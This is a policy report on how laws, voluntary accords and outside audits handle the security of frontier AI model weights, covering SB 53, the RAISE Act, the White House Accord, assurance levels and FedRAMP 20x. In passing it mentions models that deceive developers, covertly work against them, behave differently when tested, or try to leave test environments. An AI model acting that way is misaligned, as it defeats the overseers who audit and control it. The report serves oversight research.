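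This objection is fairly weak when applied to security. A company can replace an obsolete measure and explain why, so it need not keep paying for a useless control. Writing the explanations is a burden, but not a large one for the companies that train frontier models. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is stronger, because a company that uses a substitute cannot know in advance whether the AI Office will accept it. However, more detail would reduce that uncertainty, as would advance approval of the kind TSA gives to pipeline plans.

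Critics who find such commitments too loose have better evidence, though it concerns company policies rather than the code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for Anthropic. The paper found that phrases such as "as appropriate" and "may consider" left outsiders unable to tell whether a company had met its commitments. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They also reflect what companies had written, which may differ from what they do.

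The code should improve on those policies, because it requires every signatory to state a goal, meet set objectives and explain departures. But its security appendix uses "as appropriate" five times, and three of those uses concern outside reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report flaws. These are the measures most likely to reveal that a company's description of its own security is wrong.

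### European standards

Companies may rely on the code until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law. Unlike the code, such a standard would give companies that comply with it a legal presumption that they meet the duties it covers.

The Commission's main request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC concerned high-risk systems, so their work on cybersecurity, which includes the draft standard prEN 18282, mostly supports Article 15. Delays to the standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. A standard for high-risk systems would help a company that sells recruitment software, but it would not settle how to protect a frontier model's weights from a state. Developers and the AI Office still have only the clause in Article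 55 and the code to guide them on that.

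## California and New York: companies write their own security standard

The EU's code sets a minimum class of attacker that every signatory must plan for, but California and New York set no minimum. Their laws require a large AI developer to write and publish a description of how it protects its model weights, and the state enforces compliance with that description.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both laws are AI-specific in scope, since they apply only to developers of very large models, and they let each company choose its own defences.

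### What California requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, responding to incidents and using national and international standards. One of the ten is securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

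That clause covers tampering and theft, whether by staff or outsiders. It leaves out research secrets and training data, and it doesn't specify any controls, class of attacker or level of protection. HIPAA is also technology-neutral, but it gives clinics a list of specifications to adopt or argue against.

The Act does not define "unreleased". The word could mean weights the developer has not published for download, or only the weights of models not yet on the market. The first reading makes more sense, because the Act uses a separate word, "deploy", for offering a model to customers, and the weights of a model already on the market are still worth stealing.

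A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need approval for any change, even one that weakens its security. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or its cybersecurity if it describes the kind of material removed, explains why, and keeps the full text for five years.

The reporting duty is weak on theft. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident are catastrophic harm, loss of control that hurts someone, and a model that deceives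 its developer in a dangerous way. If spies copied a model and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would probably have nothing to report. M.D. Anderson, by contrast, had to report its lost devices even though HHS never showed that anyone had read the data.

### New York drops its duty of reasonable care

New York began with something close to the reasonable-measures draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the bill, as the legislature passed it, for requiring reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections. The advocacy group thought this requirement would give the public recourse against a company that failed to protect them.

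Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's rather than defining what was reasonable, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The largest developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

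New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could perhaps require more detail on security without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of the state's own, but SB 53 gives it no general power to set security requirements.

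On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives that would add a federal definition of the models to regulate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes broad preemption and wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when California's governor proposed to strengthen it.

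SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The second exception could matter for a company that sells to the military.

### Two thresholds and the duties they trigger

SB 53 uses training compute to decide which models it covers and revenue to decide how much their developers must do. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

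| Duty or penalty in SB 53 | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about following its framework |
| Publish and follow a framework, including security for weights | No | Yes |
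| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Davis Polk describes its duties as two-tiered too, with the heaviest on large frontier developers.

Under these laws, a fifty-person laboratory that trained a very dangerous model with 2 × 10^26 operations but had $40 million in revenue last year must publish the model's release date and supported languages, but does not have to describe how it guards the weights. This is true even if investors have given it several billion dollars, because the test counts revenue and ignores capital. The EU code gives such a laboratory almost no relief on security, and RAND's levels give it none.

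The revenue test is easy to apply, and it spares a university spin-off from writing documents that only a large compliance department can produce. The legislature also acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then require further legislation. But revenue is a poor guide to what a thief would gain. Unlike a small merchant's card records, the weights of a company with few customers can be as valuable as any other company's.

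### Frontier models below the compute threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A law written for the most capable models may therefore not cover several of them.

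A difference in counting does not seem to explain the shortfall. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code, now uses a good deal of compute. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and quotes the company as having used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations in many cases.

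The statute adds the compute used to improve a model to the compute used to train it. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 4 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the improved version is a frontier model although neither step passed the threshold. The rule is less clear for distillation, in which a developer trains a new, smaller model from scratch to imitate a large one. The statute does not clearly count the large model's compute towards the small one's total. New York's original Act explicitly covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that the March amendments removed that provision.

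Anthropic itself very probably remains covered. A company that has trained one frontier model is a frontier developer, the definition sets no time limit, and Kaplan's word "most" implies that some models did pass the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that these include Mythos and Fable.

But most of the duties depend on the model as well as the company. The framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, and the Act defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. Anthropic could therefore have to write a security framework for Fable but not for a cheaper model that is nearly as capable. A company may cover all its models in one document, but it is unclear whether the state could penalise a breach of the part that the Act did not require.

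A company could also match today's best models without becoming a frontier developer under SB 53. Nesov guesses that an early version of Fable might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that training methods developed since are about three times as efficient. If so, a rival using the newer methods could match that version with 10^26 operations. The Act covers only models that exceed that figure, so the rival would have no obligations under it, whatever its revenue. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but any steady gain in efficiency will eventually have the same effect.

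The 10^26 threshold looked sensible in 2025. In March of that year, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Legislators could reasonably expect the frontier to move well past the threshold. Informed observers still thought it had in late 2026. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

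Outsiders seem to find it hard to tell which models a compute threshold covers. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Revenue is easier to verify than compute, at least for companies that publish accounts.

The simplest fix would be a lower threshold. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25, a tenth of California's figure. Sacks objects that a cutoff there would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. That concern is fair if every covered company has the same duties, but it is much weaker for a law like California's, where a company with lower revenue would mainly have to publish some basic facts and report serious incidents.

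LawAI, a legal research group, recommends compute as an initial filter, with tests of a model's capabilities as a promising complement. The compute threshold must be low enough to include the models that need testing, because those it excludes won't be tested. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Unlike raw compute, pretraining loss captures gains from more efficient training but misses whatever reinforcement learning adds.

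### How specific the companies' frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues assess 12 companies' safety frameworks, and part of their assessment bears directly on weights. They look for pairs of measurable conditions. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, the company must already have a stated level of protection in place, or pause. For weights, a framework might require defences at RAND's SL3 for a model that can give expert help with biological weapons.

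Few frameworks come close to this. Companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. The median score for risk treatment was 21%. Risk treatment includes protection against theft of weights and against models copying themselves out, but also safeguards against misuse, so the score is only a rough guide to security. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

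Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry relax its standards together. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. SB 53 should help, because a company must now publish a reason for each material change. The company can still drop a commitment, but outsiders can see that it did.

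Anthropic's actions in late 2026 show how much depends on the company's own judgement. It postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The delay may well have been responsible. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure makes it more likely that the delay happened, but it doesn't show whether the improved defences would stop a capable thief.

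### What the state can enforce

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes no framework, makes a materially misleading statement about it, or fails to follow it. The attorney general cannot sue because the framework promises too little. In effect, each company chooses which of the three drafts it will live under:

| What the company promises | What the attorney general would have to prove |
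|---|---|
| "We encrypt every stored copy of our weights." | One copy was unencrypted |
| "Our defences can withstand organised criminals." | Criminals could have got in |
| "We take security measures appropriate to the risk." | The measures were inappropriate, though the company never defined the word |

A company that makes the first promise breaks the law if it misses one server in ten thousand, but a company that makes the third might not break it even if it encrypts nothing. The Act therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete the most useful sentences from the framework. HHS lost to M.D. Anderson because its regulation required only "a mechanism", and in California a regulated company can choose wording just as loose.

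A company's freedom to write its own standard has some limits. The framework must describe how the company approaches security for its model weights, so a prosecutor could argue that a framework with only an empty sentence on the subject does not comply. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would violate a framework. Customers and prospective employees may also prefer a company that makes firm promises.

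The penalty adds little pressure to comply. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. The total could be larger if each unencrypted copy counted as a separate violation, but the Act does not define what counts as one violation.

Someone also has to discover the violation. SB 53 does not require inspections. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the company does not have to use any. California's newer laws on AI auditors do not require developers to obtain an audit either, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The most likely source of evidence is an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has violated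 the Act, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. A security engineer who knows about the unencrypted server may qualify. But an engineer who thinks the company's promises are too weak has no violation to report, and to be protected would have to show a specific and substantial danger to the public.

### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of these laws present them as a first step rather than as finished security standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they do, so that later laws can draw on the results. A co-author of the report has since joined Anthropic. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly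 calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

HIPAA is a good precedent for this argument. When HHS chose its 13 required specifications in 2003, it could rely partly on accepted industry practice. AI developers have less accepted practice, and publishing frameworks is one way to build it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any competitor had made on each point would score 54%, three times the median. A regulator could therefore write a much stronger standard than most companies now have, using only commitments that at least one company has already made. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticises SB 53, wants federal agencies to do roughly this.

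Disclosure works less well for security than for most other subjects in a framework. Companies have good reason to redact the details that would let anyone compare their defences. Evidence about failures is also scarce if a developer does not have to report a theft until someone is hurt.

California may soon set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to the companies. On 18 November 2026, less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert group's recommendations to do so and to require independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would also have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline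 would not help with a quiet theft unless the legislature also widened the definition of a critical incident.

The state's security standards would refer to national and international standards, but few of those cover model weights yet. NIST has not drafted its overlay for AI developers, and the SL5 standard is at version 0.1.

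## Outside audits of AI companies whose systems keep changing

An outside auditor can start work before standards are settled. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord commits each company to outside assessment of its safety controls but contains no criteria for the assessor to apply. The companies also change their models so often that a finding can be out of date before the auditor has written it up.

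### The Accord's four layers

According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The Accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways.
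2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and public companies already use much the same arrangement. The risks named in the first layer concern what models can do and how they behave, not the theft of model weights. A company could count protecting its weights among the controls, but an audit that ignored it would apparently still satisfy the Accord.

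The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review. Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline falls around the start of February 2027.

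The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies agreed dates with the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team; hire an external auditor; announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

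The auditors have no deadline to finish, and they may arrive a month before the standards are in place. The White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own.

### What an auditor can attest to before the criteria exist

An auditor who starts on 31 December may have evidence, access and a date, but no standard for deciding whether the company passes. The auditor can still report test results and facts, such as that 40 people could open the storage system holding the weights on 12 January. The auditor can also check promises the company has published, for example in the security framework that California requires of large developers. But without a standard, nobody can certify that 40 people is few enough, and an auditor who applies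 a personal standard may reach a different verdict from an auditor at another company.

An auditor hired early can warn the company about draft standards that nobody could test. An auditor who also helps write the standards, however, will later be reviewing some of their own work. The payment card industry bars assessors from assessing controls they helped design, but the Accord has no such rule.

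Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord fails to define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. An evaluator might agree to examine only a few controls and report favourably on them, and customers might then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

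The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited firms. Its objection is still sound, and National Law Review, which does not sell audits, identifies the same gaps. It adds that the companies do not have to publish the reports. Detailed criteria are also no guarantee, since six scanning services that had them still certified the same flawed online shop.

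OpenAI's choice of assessors shows how much the Accord leaves open. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and said the work supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is unusually deep access. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, covers who could copy the weights.

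Tests of model behaviour are also hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make such results informative beyond the settings tested. Locked rooms and encryption keys are easier to audit because they do not behave differently when tested, as a model might.

### Checking a claim and checking against a standard

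The most detailed plan for such audits appeared in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), eight months before the Accord. The paper proposes that outside auditors verify a company's claims about its safety and security, such as its figure for training compute, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, which can include laws, industry practice and the company's own policies.

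Suppose a company claims that two employees must approve any export of its weights. An auditor could verify this by checking the approval system's settings, reading the log of past exports and having one employee try to export a file alone. The claim could be true even if a forgotten program copied the weights to an unprotected backup every night.

To decide whether the same company meets RAND's SL3, and so can withstand organised criminals, an auditor must look for that backup. The search requires a list of every place where the weights are stored, plans of the network, a simulated attack and permission to examine systems the company never mentioned. Checking a company against such a standard therefore tends to require broader access than checking one claim.

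An auditor needs extensive access to verify some claims. For example, to confirm that a company has carried out no secret training runs, an auditor would have to account for the use of nearly all its chips. Brundage and colleagues therefore match the auditor's access to the risk and to how confident people want to be in the result.

They acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI audits exist yet. Verifying a company's claims is therefore more practical for now, but as under California's law, auditors have little to check if the company promises little.

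Brundage and colleagues also warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. A company might protect its public service well with passwords, usage limits and monitoring but leave its training systems exposed. An audit of the public service would be accurate, but a thief could take the weights through the training systems and run them without any of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

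Companies reasonably fear that auditors will leak their secrets. Other industries deal with this by having auditors work on site or on monitored devices, and by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI. They also think the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

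Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which now assess OpenAI. They have an interest in demand for audits, although the paper also proposes rules that would restrict auditors, including that they should not depend heavily on any single client. Rules in other fields often treat dependence as a concern once one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that because they have so few possible clients.

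### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through a software interface; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; concealment |
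| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; security documents; decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

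Unlike RAND's security levels, an AAL measures how confident the auditor is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's security is very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if investment began soon.

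AAL-1 seems inadequate for assessing the security of model weights. The auditor works mostly through a software interface and relies on the company's own documents for the rest, so the auditor learns little about who can enter the server room. At AAL-2, an auditor should be able to detect basic failures of security controls, but the work takes months. An auditor hired on 31 December could give a board committee meeting on 31 January an AAL-1 report at best.

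### Three ways to time an audit

Audits can happen on fixed dates, like the yearly assessments of large merchants that accept payment cards. Everyone can plan for them, and a missed audit is obvious. But outsiders might not look at the company between audits, and it can tidy up just before each one.

**After a defined change.** The company or its auditor lists events that call for a new check, such as a move to another data centre. Auditors can then focus on where old findings are most likely to be wrong. As with HIPAA's evaluations, it is hard to decide which changes count. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new review.

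Software can monitor the company's systems continuously and raise an alert when something departs from the approved state. For example, it can report within minutes that somebody has switched off encryption on a server. The monitoring is only as trustworthy as the data it receives, so somebody still has to audit the monitoring.

Brundage and colleagues suggest combining yearly or half-yearly checks of slow-moving matters such as governance and general security, automated monitoring of settings and model behaviour, and reviews after events such as training runs, releases and serious incidents.

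One proposal for keeping audit findings current is that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. The certificate would also define which changes are material. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review is complete. A simpler alternative is a certificate that expires after a set time.

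Some auditors are already shortening the interval between assessments. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly testing is frequent by the standards of most auditing, but some developers release new models much more often.

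### A worked example: four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis reported that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). At that pace, a developer would release about 30 models a year, and an annual audit might examine one of them in detail.

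Auditing each model separately at AAL-1 would cost about $9 million to $18 million a year on the estimates above. The largest developers could afford that, but finding enough qualified auditors would be harder, because each audit takes at least a few weeks and the next would begin before the last had finished.

A new model does not invalidate everything the auditor found, however. Suppose an imaginary developer passes a thorough audit and then releases four models in seven weeks:

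| Finding in the audit | After a new model | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30 named people can enter the server rooms | Still holds | Twice a year, and when the company adds a site |
| Two people must approve any use of the master keys | Still holds if the same system protects the new weights | Twice a year, with a quick check of the new weights at each release |
| Copying the weights over the outgoing connection would take 185 days | May fail, since a smaller model is quicker to copy | At each release |
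| The model did not try to leave its test environment | Does not carry over | At each release |
| The model can search help pages but cannot run code | Fails when the company adds a tool, even if the model is the same | Continuously, from records of the settings |

The first release is a model of the same size with the same tools. The auditor repeats the behaviour tests, because further training can change behaviour in ways the old results do not predict. The auditor also confirms that the new weights are protected by the same keys, but does not re-examine the findings about the building.

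The second model is a quarter of the size of the first, so a thief could copy it in a quarter of the time. The auditor therefore has to reconsider the cap on outgoing data, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

With the third release, the company lets its model browse the web and run code. The old finding on tool access is now false. The tests of whether the model tries to leave its environment also need new scenarios, because the model has new ways to leave.

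The company uses the fourth model to manage its own servers and gives it an administrator's account. This casts doubt on the finding about key management, because the rule that two people must approve is much weaker if the model can act as one of them. The finding therefore remains valid after most releases, but the auditor should check it again whenever a model gains access to the systems that hold the keys.

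An audit finding can also remain true but no longer show that security is adequate. If the fourth model is far better than its predecessors at designing biological weapons, more capable attackers will want it. The same 30 people can still enter the same rooms, but the company may now need to withstand attacks by a state, having previously planned for criminals.

Separating the findings in this way would probably spare the auditor most of the work at each release. It would miss some changes, because companies also alter instructions, filters and tools between releases, and use some models internally before customers see them. The auditor would need continuous monitoring of those settings.

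### How FedRAMP built up a backlog

The US government has faced a similar problem with cloud services, which their providers update constantly. For about 15 years, its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked the security of cloud services for federal agencies. It traditionally sorted them into low, moderate and high tiers by how much harm a security failure could do. The high tier is for systems whose failure could kill people or have catastrophic effects.

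Under FedRAMP's traditional process, a provider documented its controls from NIST's 800-53 catalogue in a package of hundreds or thousands of pages. It also had to hire an outside assessor and find an agency willing to sponsor it, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). Unlike HHS's HIPAA audits, which reached very few organisations, FedRAMP required a full review of every provider seeking approval, which created a queue.

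FedRAMP (2025) describes the programme as "operating in crisis" in October 2024, at the start of the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and the programme planned to complete only 50 that year. Final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes almost two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

Providers also needed approval for significant changes to services that had already passed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the wait was four to 12 months. The imaginary AI developer would release about 10 to 30 models in that time.

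FedRAMP cleared the backlog by September 2025. It moved nearly all its staff to the task and cut the final review to under 30 days. Its board also changed the purpose of that review from eliminating all risk to making sure that agencies had the information to decide for themselves. Some of the extra speed therefore came from asking less of the reviewers.

### Machine-readable evidence and notices of change

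In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a replacement process called 20x. Mondaq's *Time For A Change* explains that providers demonstrate a set of outcomes, the Key Security Indicators, and largely choose and justify their own methods. They support their claims with automated checks whose results other software can read.

A provider might, for example, run a program every hour that lists all administrator accounts and reports any without multifactor authentication. The assessor can review the program's code and check what would make it report a failure, which is better evidence than a written claim that all administrators use multifactor authentication. FedRAMP expects providers to update their evidence automatically as changes occur, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026). In this report's terms, 20x is an outcome-based standard with continuous checks.

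FedRAMP has also replaced advance approval of most changes with notices. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification*, a provider must first decide which kind of change it is making:

- **Routine recurring changes** are part of ordinary operations, such as fixing known flaws. Under an earlier version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, providers did not need to send a formal notice of these.
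- **Adaptive changes** adjust parts of the service that already exist. The earlier version required notice within ten business days after the provider finished the change.
- **Transformative changes** add, replace or remove parts of the service. The earlier version advised providers to have an outside assessor review them.
- **A change of certification class** requires a new assessment.

FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) stresses that providers must still manage changes strictly. But providers classify their own changes, and it is not obvious how to classify a new AI model. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot could call the change adaptive, because customers still have a chatbot, or transformative, because it has replaced the most important component. If it chose "adaptive" under the earlier rule, agencies might learn about the new model two weeks after the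 switch.

### What the pilots found

FedRAMP ran its first 20x pilot, for the low tier, from April to September 2025. It received 26 complete packages and had reviewed 13 of them by the end of the pilot, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. People still had to read the automated evidence. The submissions ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing", and FedRAMP concluded that assessors would have to abandon their usual method of checking one control at a time.

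The second pilot, for the moderate tier, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP's recap (2026) reports 14 qualifying submissions. A first group of up to three providers received authorisation on 6 March, and six more had it by 27 April. Reviews went faster when providers stated clearly what would count as a failed check. Assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply they should test. The new format gave them better evidence but did not specify how much was enough. The Accord's auditors will have the same difficulty.

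FedRAMP's officials believe 20x improves security, but they are judging their own reform, and their recaps don't compare breaches under the old and new systems. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, acknowledged in May 2026 that many agency officials did not yet know how to evaluate the new packages.

The programme opened 20x to all providers in June 2026 under new rules, which replace the three tiers with four classes, from the entry-level Class A to Class D, which corresponds to the old high tier. FedRAMP (2026) says the classes let providers invest more and offer more assurance as agencies' interest grows. Tying assurance to customer demand makes sense for a company new to the market, but it would suit model weights badly, since they can be dangerous before anyone buys access to the model. The rules become mandatory in January 2027, and certifications under the old process end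 on 31 December 2028.

Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity, an AI search company, had received the first full FedRAMP 20x certification at Class C, roughly the old moderate tier. By 3 November there were also seven Class A certifications. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government had pilot certifications, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process.

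These certifications are weak evidence about the security of model weights. FedRAMP's newer guidance limits an assessment to the systems that can directly affect customers' information. Some of the defences assessed will also protect the weights of the model that serves those customers, but a separate cluster where the company trains its next model could fall outside the assessment.

FedRAMP has made the least progress with the tier whose systems most resemble a frontier laboratory's. Thompson doubted that 20x could fully replace the old process for high-impact systems. FedRAMP designed 20x for software companies that rent their infrastructure, but high-impact systems often involve physical data centres. A Class D pilot is due between October 2026 and March 2027, and as of early November FedRAMP had not issued a 20x certification at that level.

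## A worked example: writing a HIPAA-style rule for model weights

The auditors whom AI companies have promised to hire still need a standard to apply. A quick way to write one would be to take HIPAA's Security Rule and replace patient data with model weights. The rule below does this as an illustration and has no legal force.

A developer must:

1. ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the model weights it creates, receives, stores or sends;
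2. protect the weights against reasonably anticipated threats to their security or integrity;
3. protect them against reasonably anticipated uses and disclosures that its written access policy does not allow;
4. make sure that its workforce complies.

When choosing security measures, the developer must consider HIPAA's four factors: its size and capabilities, its existing systems, cost and risk. It must analyse the risks, and it may decline an addressable measure on the same terms as a clinic can under HIPAA.

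The third duty needed the most rewriting. In HIPAA, it refers to a separate privacy rule that sets out who may use or receive patient data. No equivalent law governs who may use a model's weights, so the rewritten duty relies on the developer's own policy. A developer could therefore make the duty easier to meet by writing a permissive policy.

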